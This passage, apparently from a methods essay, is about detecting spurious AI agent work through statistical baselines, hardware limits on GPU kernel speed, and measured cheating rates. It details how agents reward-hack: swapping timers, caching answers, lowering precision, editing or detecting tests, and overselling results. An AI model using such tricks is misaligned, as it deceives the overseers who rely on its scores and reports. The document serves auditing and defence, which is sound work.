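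The growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the 30-task example, multiplying the 16-hour horizon by 2.3 raises the chance of a perfect record from 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 140.

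If the company thinks the true horizon is equally likely to be 7, 16 or 37 hours, the chance of a perfect record is the average of the chances for those three horizons, or about 1 in 400. Almost all of that comes from the 37-hour case. When a baseline is uncertain, how surprising a perfect record is depends mostly on the most optimistic plausible estimate.

### 3. Borrow from similar work

Suppose the company starts giving agents a new kind of contract review. With partial pooling, it would start from the success rates on similar kinds of work and move towards the new work's own rate as results come in. This is a compromise between treating the work as completely new and waiting for data, which would leave the company without a baseline for months, and assuming that agents will do exactly as well as they do on other legal work, which is probably wrong.

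For success rates, the usual tool is the beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers between 0 and 1. If honest agents average 90% across similar kinds of work, and the rates for those kinds have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, then Beta(18, 2) describes them well. It carries the same weight as 20 earlier results, 18 of them successes. After *s* successes in *n* audited pieces of the new work, the estimate becomes

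(18 + *s*) / (20 + *n*)

Six successes in ten would give 24/30, or 80%, which lies between the 60% observed and the 90% borrowed.

Pooling also changes how surprising a perfect record is. If the company knew that the honest success rate was exactly 90%, the chance of 20 successes in 20 would be 0.9^20, or 12%. With Beta(18, 2) it is

(18 × 19) / (38 × 39) = 23%

The average rate is still 90%, but the rate for this kind of work could be 97%, and a perfect record is far more common at that rate. If similar kinds of work varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, the chance of a perfect record would be about 46%. The company should make this calculation before it adds the 20 results to the baseline, because including them would make the suspicious record look normal.

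Here the average stays at 90%, but uncertainty about something that affects all 20 tasks together makes both very good and very bad records more likely. In the earlier example, differences between tasks made a perfect record less likely because that example corrected an average that was too high.

METR's data give some direct evidence that pooling works. METR originally fitted a separate slope for each AI model, then tried one slope for all of them. It tested both versions by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results, and the shared slope gave better predictions. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the shared slope did better, on 11 of 12 measures. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope is about 0.84. At that value, an agent with a 160-hour horizon has about a one in seven chance of completing all 30 tasks.

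The hard part is deciding what counts as similar. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

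With a slope of 1, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes implies about 8 successes on the 30 tasks. A horizon 33 times longer implies about 26. A company that took its baseline from the benchmark and applied it to messy internal work would consider a fabricated 26 out of 30 perfectly average. METR itself warns against this use, since its tasks are self-contained and have automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. (Naam's comparison mixes different tasks and ways of judging success, so the exact ratios deserve less trust than the direction.)

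A company can test its own choice of similar work the way METR tested its slopes. It takes a kind of work it knows well, hides the results, predicts them from its results on the other kinds, and checks how far off the prediction was. Doing this for every familiar kind of work also gives the company the numbers it needs for the next step.

### 4. Widen the limits for overdispersion

Results usually vary more than simple formulas predict, which statisticians call overdispersion. Hospital regulators met this problem when they began comparing hospitals on indicators such as readmission rates. Large hospitals treat so many patients that their rates would be almost identical if they differed only by chance. But the rates also differed for many ordinary reasons that nobody had measured, such as the mix of patients, so limits based on chance alone marked far too many hospitals as outliers.

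The statistician David Spiegelhalter set out a remedy in *Handling over-dispersion of performance indicators* (2005). He calculates a z-score for each hospital by dividing the gap between its observed and expected results by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. If chance were the only cause of variation, the squared z-scores would average about 1. If their actual average, φ, is well above 1, he multiplies the width of the limits by √φ.

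Suppose the company's hidden-results test gives an average squared z-score (φ) of 4. Its limits should then be twice as wide. A threshold meant to be three standard deviations above the mean is really only 1.5 above it, so it flags about 1 honest batch in 15 instead of 1 in 740, which is about 50 times as many false alarms as the company planned for.

Genuine outliers could inflate φ and widen the limits so much that the outliers fall inside them. To prevent that, Spiegelhalter first pulled in the extreme z-scores, for example by replacing the top and bottom tenth with the values at those cut-offs. An anomaly trigger needs the same protection, because some of the old results in its baseline may be undetected fakes.

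Multiplying works badly when batches differ greatly in size, and Spiegelhalter's other method suits that case better. It adds a fixed variance, τ², for real differences between hospitals or, here, kinds of work. The variance of a success rate over *n* tasks is then

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + τ²

With *p* = 0.9 and 2,000 tasks, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a three-standard-deviation limit is 92%. If honest rates differ between kinds of work by τ = 6.5 points, that limit will flag many good agents. Including τ raises the limit to about 110%, which no agent can reach. For a new kind of work, then, no success rate is high enough to be suspicious on its own, however many tasks the agent has done.

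The Beta(18, 2) calculation already includes the 6.5 points, so a company that uses it should not add them again.

Repeated runs of one task need a similar correction. Nguyen and Fithian allow for correlation between runs of the same agent on the same task, and METR tried a version with a correlation of 0.1. That correlation multiplies the variance of the number of successes in *n* runs by 1 + 0.1 × (*n* − 1). For six runs, the variance is only 1.5 times as large, but the chance that an agent with an average success rate of 50% succeeds in all six rises from 1.6% to 4.5%.

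### 5. Correct for selection

The company may see only the best of many attempts. If honest scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A single honest attempt would score that high about once in 160 tries.

If one attempt has probability *F* of scoring below some value, the best of *k* independent attempts has probability *F*^*k* of scoring below it. A threshold that flags 1% of single attempts therefore has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of flagging the best of 100. To flag only 1% of those best results, the company must raise the threshold from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. The same calculation, with *k* = 2, applies to the selective repeats that might explain Mendel's close fits.

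Selection can happen in several places. An agent may try a problem 100 times and submit its best answer, a vendor may show only its best demonstration, and the company may investigate whichever of its 100 agents tops the monthly ranking. In each case, the company should record the total number of attempts, including unreported ones.

Repeated attempts at one task vary less than attempts at different tasks because they share the task's difficulty. In the example from step 1, only the run variance of 16 and the grader variance of 9 remain between attempts, so the standard deviation is 5 points instead of 10. The best of 100 attempts should therefore score about 12.5 points above the task's average. About 36% of that gain, or 4.5 points, is luck with the grader and will disappear if someone else marks the same output. The other 8 points reflect the real quality of that output, but we wouldn't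 expect the agent to repeat them on a new run.

So we should expect a drop of 4 or 5 points on a second marking when the selection was honest. The drop is not evidence of cheating, although an auditor who didn't know about the other 99 attempts could easily think it was.

On pass-or-fail tasks, extra attempts help only where success is possible. An agent that succeeds on 20% of runs, independently, will succeed at least once in ten runs 89% of the time. But the GPT-5 agent failed all six runs on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it can't do those tasks, its success rate with unlimited attempts would level off at about two thirds. Six failures don't prove that success is impossible, so the real ceiling is probably somewhat higher. Still, a claim of 95% on such tasks would need another explanation, even if the agent had made a hundred attempts at each.

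### 6. Check where the failures fall

Two agents can have the same total score but very different results on individual tasks. Exam designers study such differences with person-fit statistics, which measure whether someone's right and wrong answers follow the difficulty of the questions. A candidate who misses easy questions and gets hard ones right may have copied, seen some of the questions in advance, or marked answers in the wrong row of the answer sheet.

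The simplest method counts pairs of tasks in which the agent failed the easier one and succeeded on the harder one. It needs only a ranking by difficulty. A more precise method uses *p*, the predicted success rate for each task from step 2. It adds up the logarithms of *p* for each success and 1 − *p* for each failure, subtracts the total expected from honest work, and divides by the standard deviation of that total under honest work. Scores near zero are normal, and a large negative score means that the failures are on unexpected tasks.

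The table applies both tools to three possible records on the 30 tasks, for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| 1-hour successes | 4-hour successes | 16-hour successes | Total | Reversed pairs | Fit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 22 | 23 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 | 103 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 | +1.6 |

A threshold on the total treats the top two rows the same, although the second is very unusual. An honest agent with this horizon would fail five or more of the ten 1-hour tasks only about once in 7,000 runs. With so few tasks, the fit score doesn't closely follow a bell curve, so a company should simulate honest records to learn how rare a given score is.

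Neither tool flags the perfect record in the bottom row, because a record with no failures can't have one in the wrong place. Person-fit statistics can therefore supplement a threshold on the total but can't replace it.

They also depend on ranking tasks correctly by difficulty, and the time a task takes humans can be a misleading guide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded on about 60% of METR's 1-to-2-hour tasks and none of its 2-to-4-hour tasks. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that this had little to do with length. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, and AI companies were cautious at the time about training models in cybersecurity. An auditor who ranked tasks by human time alone could flag an honest agent for being weak in one subject. It helps to estimate difficulty from other agents' results, as Nguyen and Fithian do,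 but a weakness that only one agent has will still look odd.

METR's data on Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. On one machine-learning task, the success rate rose from 0% for the previous model to 100%, and on another it rose from 25% to 100%. The tasks were publicly available, so the model might have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Other tests also showed that the model was particularly good at optimisation problems of this kind. METR had good reason to check, but it concluded that the scores seemed legitimate, and the model had probably improved.

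### When no similar work exists

Sometimes no other task has a spread of results that it would be sensible to borrow, as with the evaluations that METR asked models to design. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above" the bar on that task in November 2026, and that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks like this, and success on them depends on its staff's opinion of the result. A company that received an excellent evaluation design from an agent would have almost no basis for saying how unusual it was.

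The company can widen the interval. If it has no idea of the honest success rate, it might treat every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The chance of *n* successes in *n* tasks is then 1/(*n* + 1), so 20 out of 20 has a chance of about 5%. If the company had guessed a rate of 50%, it would have put that chance at about one in a million. But the 5% figure still assumes that all rates are equally likely, and someone who thinks agents are usually either very good or hopeless at a new kind of work should expect perfect records more often.

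The company can also audit a larger random share of the new work, which replaces assumptions with data. This is slow because the threshold depends on rare results. If the company audits 100 pieces of work and finds that all are genuine and none passes a proposed threshold, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of pieces). At 9,900 genuine results a month, a 3% rate would mean almost 300 false flags. Lowering that upper end to 1% takes about 300 audited genuine results, with none passing the threshold.

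If the company can't run those audits, it should say that it can't set a threshold on the score yet. The calculation often leads to the same conclusion anyway, as with the 110% limit above. When the plausible range for honest work reaches the highest possible score, any threshold on that score either never fires or fires on excellent honest work at an unknown rate. The random audits should continue in the meantime, to catch some of the spurious work and build the missing baseline. Triggers that don't depend on the usual spread of honest results, such as one for a physically impossible result, can stay on too.

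## Limits that a genuine result cannot pass

A threshold set at a true limit, one that no genuine result can pass, has a false-positive rate of zero, and the rate will stay there when agents are ten times better. It therefore doesn't need the regular updating that a threshold based on a baseline needs as honest work improves.

Suppose the company with 10,000 results a month adds a trigger of this kind, and 5 of its 100 spurious results pass the limit. The trigger adds only five flags to the auditors' queue, all correct, whether 5% or 40% of genuine work scores above 98%. It misses the other 95 spurious results, so it can't replace the threshold on the score.

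Writing programs for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, is one of the few kinds of work with a calculable limit.

### The minimum running time of a GPU program

A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a model's work on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. People usually score a new kernel by its speed-up, the running time of a standard version divided by that of the new one. The standard version often comes from PyTorch, a widely used AI library.

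In March 2026, Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA, which makes the chips, proposed comparing a kernel's running time with the shortest time the hardware allows. Their benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench*, has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. SOL stands for "speed of light", an engineers' nickname for a hardware limit.

A kernel has to do some number of arithmetic operations and move some number of bytes to and from memory. The chip can do both at once, so the minimum time is whichever takes longer:

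*T*_SOL = max(total operations / operations per second, total bytes / bytes per second)

A tool called SOLAR calculates this in three steps. It runs the PyTorch version and records each operation and the size of each array. It then rewrites the operations in a standard mathematical notation and counts the arithmetic and the memory traffic, assuming that intermediate results stay on the chip where possible. Finally, it divides each count by the chip's corresponding peak rate.

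One of the problems multiplies two matrices and adds a third array to the result. This takes about 54 billion operations and moves about 126 MB of data, or 427 operations per byte. NVIDIA's B200 chip moves 8 TB a second, so moving the data takes at least 0.016 ms. The arithmetic takes longer, and SOLAR calculates a minimum time of 0.06 ms, which implies a peak of about 900 trillion operations a second.

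The benchmark turns a kernel's time, *T*_k, into a score using this limit and the time of a good existing kernel, *T*_b:

score = (*T*_b − *T*_SOL) / ((*T*_k − *T*_SOL) + (*T*_b − *T*_SOL))

A new kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the existing kernel's time and 1 if it reaches the limit. If the existing kernel takes 0.18 ms, a new one that takes 0.12 ms scores 0.67. A reported time of 0.04 ms would be below the limit and score 1.2, which should be impossible. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the limit as a reason to audit both the kernel and the limit.

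They have good reason to check both. SOLAR uses the sizes of arrays but not the values in them, so it can't detect when repeated or structured data would let a kernel legitimately skip some work. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from KernelBench, an older benchmark. The reference program multiplies two matrices, keeps only the largest number in each row, and subtracts the row's average. The average of a single number is that number, so the answer is always zero. A kernel that just writes zeros is correct, and it can beat any limit that counts the multiplication. Hari and colleagues dropped the problem, though they concede that this is arguably a valid optimisation.

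The limit also depends on the precision of the numbers. GPUs do 16-bit arithmetic faster than 32-bit arithmetic, so a limit calculated for 32-bit numbers could flag a kernel that is allowed to use 16-bit ones. Hari and colleagues therefore use the 16-bit limit, and flag a kernel only if it is more than 10% faster than that, to allow for timing noise.

Mistakes like these can stay hidden for a long time. If honest kernels take ten times the real minimum, a limit that is 20% too high flags none of them. It starts to flag honest work only when agents get close to that minimum.

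### Fakes that stay inside the limit

While agents were optimising kernels for SOL-ExecBench, the evaluators rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total) for reward hacking, which means scoring well through a loophole instead of doing the task.

| What the kernel did | Submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision than the problem required, then converted the answer back | 259 | Tighter limits on numerical error |
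| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | Checking that those functions are unchanged |
| Moved work to a queue that the timer didn't watch | 100 | Banning extra queues |
| Saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing | 67 | Fresh inputs at new memory addresses for each run |
| Other methods, such as doing the calculation only once | 29 | Repeated random tests, thread counts and code review |

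Lin and colleagues credit these rejections to checks made while the kernel ran and to an AI model that read the code. The hardware limit did not cause them, because a fake can be much too fast to be genuine and still be slower than the limit. Some of the agents' kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time. A fake could cut such a kernel's time by 90% without crossing the limit. Lower precision, the most common trick, is even less likely to cross it. If it doubles a kernel's speed, the kernel passes the limit only if it already took less than twice the minimum time.

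Hari and colleagues found the same thing on 59 KernelBench problems. Their limit check fired less often than their other checks, so they concluded that most cheating isn't fast enough to beat the hardware limit. Together, the checks removed 7 to 314 attempts from each version of their agent, for cheating or for merely calling existing library code. Without those checks, one version's average speed-up would have been 5.34 instead of 2.85.

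They did find a second use for the calculation. It lists the work that a kernel ought to do, and they gave that list to an AI reviewer to help it notice when a kernel had skipped a step. (The 14.5% is specific to agents competing against a timer, and measured cheating rates on other work are very different.)

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

A year earlier, in February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI had published kernel results without ruling out impossible ones. Its system, the AI CUDA Engineer, uses language models to write kernels and repeatedly improve them. (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs.) *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speed-ups of up to 381 times on one operation and 147 times on another. The median speed-up over 250 tasks was only 1.34 times, but the publicity was about kernels 10 to 100 times faster.

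Outsiders started testing the kernels within days. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*, a repost of a news report, one user found that Sakana's system made things three times slower. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in the code. Tri Dao, an expert on fast GPU programs, reportedly said that the results were about 30 times above the theoretical maximum. Dao's objection is the one that matters here because a reviewer can raise it knowing only the hardware's specifications and the size of the problem, without first finding the bug.

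Sakana soon admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces the statement. In an interview summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated*, the chief executive put the real improvement at closer to 10% to 100%.

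Later checks had similar results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of Sakana's system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. Without the tasks that had known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. They also give examples of fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Hari and colleagues reviewed kernels from Sakana's original archive and rejected the ones that cheated or only called library code. On the 52 problems that still had an acceptable kernel, they found an average speed-up of 1.13 times.

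*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, calculates the minimum time NVIDIA's H100 chip needs to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the standard method. The method requires 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion, and the chip can do about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms. Memory traffic needs only 0.029 ms, so the arithmetic sets the limit. If a kernel's measured time is less than 0.138 ms, "something is wrong".

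The lab also advises looking closely at any kernel that comes very near the limit, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the hardware. This is sensible for now, but "very near the limit" is an ordinary anomaly threshold, and it will flag more legitimate kernels as agents improve.

Evaluators changed the tests as well. The lab enlarged problems that had run in microseconds, because the fixed time needed to start a kernel had hidden any difference in quality. Lange, Sun and colleagues test each kernel on several input sizes and starting conditions. *CANN Bench* (2026) applies hardware limits to a different kind of AI chip, and gives credit for speed only if the submitted kernel can be seen running on that chip. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) adds hidden tests.

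A very large speed-up is no longer proof of cheating. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents made one kernel 1,101 times faster than the PyTorch version. The task is to pick the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list. When the list has 2,048 items or fewer, every item qualifies, so the new kernel skips the scoring, while PyTorch still does it. On another task, the same project saw fake speed-ups above 1,000 from a kernel that was returning saved answers. The genuine kernel for that task was 93 times faster. A threshold on speed-up would treat the genuine 1,101 and the fake results above 1,000 alike, because speed-up depends on how slow the standard version was.

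### What Madoff's strategy could have earned

Finance has a version of this test. Madoff's feeder fund, Fairfield Sentry, ranked only third among funds for smoothness of returns, but Madoff had also said how he made the money. He claimed to hold a basket of large US stocks, buy put options, which pay out if the market falls, and sell call options, giving up the gains if it rises a lot. This strategy reduces both risk and return by amounts that anyone can estimate from market prices.

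Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, did the calculation for December 1990 to October 2008, using one-month options with strike prices 5% above and below the market price. The table includes the Sharpe ratio, which is the return in excess of a safe investment's, divided by the volatility.

| | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
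| The stated strategy, simulated | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.66 |
| US stock index | 9.64% | 14.28% | about 0.35 |

The reported return was quite ordinary, but its volatility was less than a quarter of what the strategy would have produced. The fund's correlation with the market was also too low. Bernard and Boyle found that the strategy's correlation with the index should always be above 0.73 under the standard model of option prices with typical market parameters. A 2005 submission to the SEC had put the fund's correlation at 0.3.

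The simulated strategy's Sharpe ratio was also too high. It was almost twice the index's, and options can't improve the ratio by that much in Bernard and Boyle's model. The simulation priced puts and calls from the same measure of expected volatility, but in reality puts cost relatively more and calls earn relatively less. Correcting for this cut the strategy's return by about 5 percentage points a year. The result exceeded the limit because the simulation was faulty, with no fraud involved.

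Analysts have examined whether different options or unusually good stock picking could explain Madoff's returns. *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata* reports that Riskdata, a risk-analysis firm, varied the options' strike prices (the prices at which their holder can buy or sell), maturities and renewal frequency, and at best matched the index's performance. Bernard and Boyle cite a study in which matching Madoff's returns required adding 8.5% a year from stock picking. They point out that the real cost of options would raise that figure, and that someone with such skill would not have needed to buy so much protection.

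But the limit applies only to the strategy Madoff described. The SEC's *Exhibit 0137*, a submission to the regulator, allowed that the returns might be real but come "from some process other than the one being advertised", and said that this would also justify an investigation. That is right, because a result that is impossible by the stated method proves that the description of the method or the result is false, though not which one.

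### Proved limits, conjectures and records

Limits differ in how sure anyone can be of them, and a company should know which kind it is using.

The strongest limits are mathematically proved. For example, any method that sorts ten items by comparing two at a time must sometimes make at least 22 comparisons, however capable the agent using it. This is because ten items can be in 3,628,800 different orders, and 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2,097,152 cases. The proof doesn't cover methods that sort without comparing items, such as those that sort numbers by their digits.

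One of the hardware limits is firmer than the other. A matrix kernel has to read its inputs and write its answer, so the 0.029 ms for memory traffic is hard to avoid when the inputs are random. The 0.138 ms for arithmetic assumes the standard way of multiplying matrices, and a better method could beat it. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to replace eight half-size multiplications with seven. If the extra additions were free, using it once would lower the limit to about 0.121 ms, more than 10% below the original figure. In practice the additions aren't free and no kernel runs at the chip's full rate, so Strassen's method is unlikely to cause false alarms soon.

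Conjectured limits are weaker still, even when experts have relied on them for decades. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. Under a similar hypothesis, the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network could not fall below 3.

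In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses. Their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

A research group that flagged every claim to beat these exponents would have been right every time until that month, and might well have started rejecting such claims unread. It would then have rejected one of the year's most important results in computer science. Conjectured limits are especially risky as triggers when agents are improving, because the best agents are the most likely to break one honestly. Flagging these claims is still useful, since most are wrong, but a flagged proof should go to a checker and never be rejected automatically.

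A trigger based on measured running time would have missed the discovery, and the group would have noticed it only by reading the claim. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring extra overhead.

The best result so far is the weakest limit. If 100 honest results are equally good apart from luck, the last one has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best. A new record therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 100 in favor of faking, even if every fake sets a record. After ten results, the maximum is 10. When agents are improving, honest records are more common and the ratio is lower. SOL-ExecBench sensibly uses its best existing kernels as the halfway mark in its score and expects to replace them as better ones appear.

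### Work with no computable limit

Nobody can calculate the best possible contract review or evaluation design, but the company may be able to find a limit on part of the job, most easily on the time and resources the agent used. If an agent reports running 200 experiments of 30 minutes each on four machines, the job needs at least 25 hours. If it finished in 6, the report is wrong, perhaps because the experiments were shorter than claimed. This limit applies however capable the agent is, but the company has to get the times from its own logs, not from the agent.

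Errors in an answer key can also provide a rough limit. Suppose 10 of the 200 answers in a key are wrong, and the company knows which. An agent that gets every question right will score 95%. One that scores 100% has agreed with all ten mistakes, which suggests that it has seen the key. (This works best for odd mistakes, such as typing errors. If the key contains a natural misunderstanding, an honest agent may share it.)

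The company can also ask how the agent got its result, then work out what that method could achieve, as Bernard and Boyle did. It should try a range of assumptions, as Riskdata did, so that one poor assumption doesn't make a genuine result look impossible. If an agent says it improved a sales forecast by using last year's weather data, the company can fit a few simple models to the same data and see whether the forecast improves at all. If the company can't reproduce the gain, that is weaker evidence than a calculated limit, since the agent may have used the data better, but the auditor will know what to ask about.

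If none of this gives a usable limit, the company is left with a baseline and random audits. It should expect honest agents to pass the best result a human has ever achieved, so that record can't serve as a limit, even though it looks like a fixed number.

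## Estimating how often excellent-looking work is spurious

The company with 10,000 results a month has so far assumed that 1% of them are spurious. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on that figure. With the original trigger, 15% of flags are right if the base rate is 1%, 67% if it is 10%, and only 2% if it is 0.1%.

Researchers have found that agents cheat in anywhere from less than 0.1% to more than 75% of runs. Because the published rates vary so much, the company has to measure its own base rate.

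### Measured rates of cheating

Published rates cover very different work, and each study draws the line around cheating in its own place.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary among the behaviors the tracker counts as cheating.

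The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model tries to find a hidden piece of text within set limits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the cheating rates from July 2026. The rates include any shortcut to the goal that was out of scope or against the rules, such as searching the web for the answer.

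Other researchers plant the shortcuts themselves. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks with flawed data. In one, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent can look up a user's typical value instead of predicting it. That raises the public score but fails on a hidden test with new users. Two AI judges decided whether each agent's gain was legitimate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) hid solution files and software bugs in text games, and the software recorded when an agent used them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used shortcuts of the kind that arise naturally, such as skipping a verification step.

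The strictest definition comes from *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026). The team audited runs of a small model it was training for office work, and confirmed a case only when it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. When evidence was missing, it left the case as unknown.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to measuring ordinary use. Zhang's team at the research organisation Transluce had an AI judge read real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce's own staff. The figures in the table are for severe "overselling", in which an agent misrepresents its success either flagrantly or with serious consequences.

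| Source | Work | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Ordinary agent tasks | 20 models, 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| Constantin | Cybersecurity tests | 5 models, 475 runs each | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Machine learning with planted shortcuts | 7 agents, 1,258 runs | 20.8% to 76.1% |
| Roth and colleagues | Text games with planted shortcuts | 12 models, 21 games | 8.5% to 28.5% |
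| Thaman | Multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts | 13 models | 0% to 13.9% |
| Accio Team | Office tasks | 1 model, 4,352 runs | 0.09% |
| Zhang | Real coding sessions, public | 4,788 sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Real coding sessions, Transluce | 3,627 sessions | 0.1% |

Ranges in the table run from the model that cheated least to the one that cheated most. In Gray Swan's test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most.

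### Why a company can't borrow one of these rates

The cheating rate for the company's own model in one of these tests isn't a reliable estimate of how often it will cheat in the company's work. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 8.5% of runs in the text games, the lowest rate of the 12 models there. It cheated in 14.1% in AISI's tests, the highest rate of five, and in 50% on BaitBench.

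Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Researchers who study cheating choose tasks that offer a way to cheat, or set agents to compete for a score, as in the GPU benchmark where evaluators rejected 14.5% of submissions. Even within BaitBench, the rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users and 16.3% on one where the data contained nothing to learn, with an average of 57% across all tasks. If 2% of a company's tasks contained equally tempting shortcuts, then at that average rate about 1.1% of its work would be spurious.

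The rates also depend on what each test counts as bad behaviour. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The agent behaved badly, but it did free the space. In other tests, a failed attempt to cheat can count against the model even though it doesn't produce an excellent-looking result. Roth and colleagues count a run of three games as one case of cheating if the agent cheated in any of them, so their rate per game would be lower.

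An agent can also look honest by doing nothing. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate on BaitBench, at 20.8%, but it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79 runs, the rate was 46.8%.

All of these figures also leave out honest mistakes and broken tests, so the company's base rate could be well above its agents' cheating rate.

Zhang's figures are the best starting guess for coding work, because nobody set a trap. But the same judge found overselling about 20 times as often in the public sessions as in Transluce's own, and the people, tasks and models all differed. The judge also leaned towards missing cases, since the team designed it to avoid false alarms on severe ones. (Collections of complaints are no help at all here. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 user reports, but nobody knows how many sessions went by without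 one.)

### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

Most of these measurements rely on a judge, and judges disagree. On BaitBench's task with nothing to learn, one AI judge found cheating in 11.7% of runs, while the other found it in 21.0% of the same runs.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this difficulty by making the tasks impossible. They took existing programming problems, kept the written instructions, and changed the automatic tests to contradict them. In one problem, the correct answer for a given input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the written instructions and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An honest agent would score zero, so the pass rate equals the cheating rate.

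The method depends on the tasks being truly impossible. To check this for the software-repair problems, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test against the known correct solution and against no solution. Up to 8.8% of the altered tests passed in one of these cases, and the researchers discarded them.

Agents in 2025 did badly, passing tests that no correct solution could pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short algorithm problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

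The rates varied greatly with the set-up. On algorithm problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under a strict one. On the repair tasks, letting the agent stop and ask for a human cut its rate from 54% to 9%. Wording helped much less in BaitBench, where a warning against invalid shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60% to 54%. A company that rewrites its instructions should therefore measure the rate again rather than assume it has fallen.

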